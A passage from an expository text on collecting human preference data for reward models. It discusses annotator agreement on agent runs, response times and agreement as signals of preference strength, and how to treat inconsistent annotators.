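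In 310 cases where two people annotated the same run, they named the same responsible part 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. Their chosen steps were within five of each other in 50.3% of cases and more than 20 apart in 38.1%. The annotators had already practised on 100 other runs and had AI-written summaries to help them navigate the runs.

People agree more often on whether a run succeeded. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently judged whether each of 1,128 runs by agents using computers and phones had succeeded. Some runs were 100 steps long. All three annotators agreed on 75% of the runs, and pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. The difference from *LongRCA Bench* is smaller than it looks, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on success or failure, but almost never on which of 156 steps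 to pick. The two studies also used different runs and annotators.

Neither study asked anyone to compare the value of two runs, so neither measures accuracy on bundle questions. Finding the decisive reply in a bundle of unrelated ones may also be easier than finding the first error in a run, where one mistake leads to others. An annotator's explanation can still help check whether they noticed a planted error, but the disagreement over steps is a reason to prefer varied combinations when assigning scores.

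### Speed and agreement as signs of a strong preference

People usually decide faster when one option is much better. Response times could therefore help to separate a spelling mistake from a dangerous medical error, which votes alone can't do. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, v is the speed at which evidence builds up and a is the distance between the thresholds. Let P be the chance of choosing the better option and T the average decision time. Then

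$$\frac{2P - 1}{T} = \frac{\tanh(av/2)}{\frac{a}{2v}\tanh(av/2)} = \frac{2v}{a}$$

So the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to v. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that v equals the difference in reward and uses this relation to recover how strong a preference is. When a is 2, doubling v from 3 to 6 is much easier to detect from decision times than from choices, because the average time halves from 0.33 to 0.17 seconds while accuracy rises only from 99.8% to almost 100%.

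With text, though, annotators spend most of their time reading. You can't detect a difference of a sixth of a second in a comparison that takes five minutes or more. Some people also read faster than others. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to deal with this by comparing response times only within groups, such as the answers of one annotator. Their method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in score. It doesn't assume that an answer given twice as fast reflects a preference twice as strong.

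With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to match its performance. But it did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI replies. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these times were uninformative because the crowdworkers also had to rate and justify their choices.

Agreement among annotators worked better. Each comparison in MultiPref has four annotations, and when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by agreement instead of speed, the reward model gained 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. It also matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. This is a reason for caution about asking annotators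 for prices, although a price can express much more than a choice between "slight" and "clear".

Agreement is also a limited signal, because four annotators will all agree about the spelling mistake and about the medical error, which doesn't show which matters more. Having four people read every large bundle also costs four times as much. A pilot at least lets designers test these signals before relying on them. Because the designers know the gaps, they can check whether each annotator answers faster, and whether annotators agree more often, when the gap is larger.

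### Answers without a settled preference

A low β in the pilot doesn't necessarily mean that annotators are bad at combining items. They may have no stable opinion about the items in the first place. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answers, each of which calls for a different response:

- Some people answer without having any preference, as with the repeated greeting. A designer should drop these answers or give them less weight.
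- Others form a preference on the spot, and it depends on what they happen to notice. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Better instructions might help.
- Some answers reflect a failure of the measurement, such as a misunderstood question, so the designer should fix the question or screen the annotators.
- The rest express a real preference, though not always a firm one, and are suitable for training.

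A richer noise model could give inconsistent annotators a lower β. This works if their answers are random, but it doesn't correct for a lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms also leaned towards lower harm ratings. When the researchers removed these annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so designers can't expect to avoid it by recruiting different people.

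Ghafouri and colleagues say that even a small set of repeated questions can reveal such problems, but they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves reward models. The pilot can partly answer this by showing whether annotators who contradict themselves on repeated questions are also less accurate on other questions with known totals. If they are, the designer has a reason to trust them less. If they are about as accurate as everyone else, removing them would discard good answers and could leave a group of annotators who are consistent because they all take the same shortcut.
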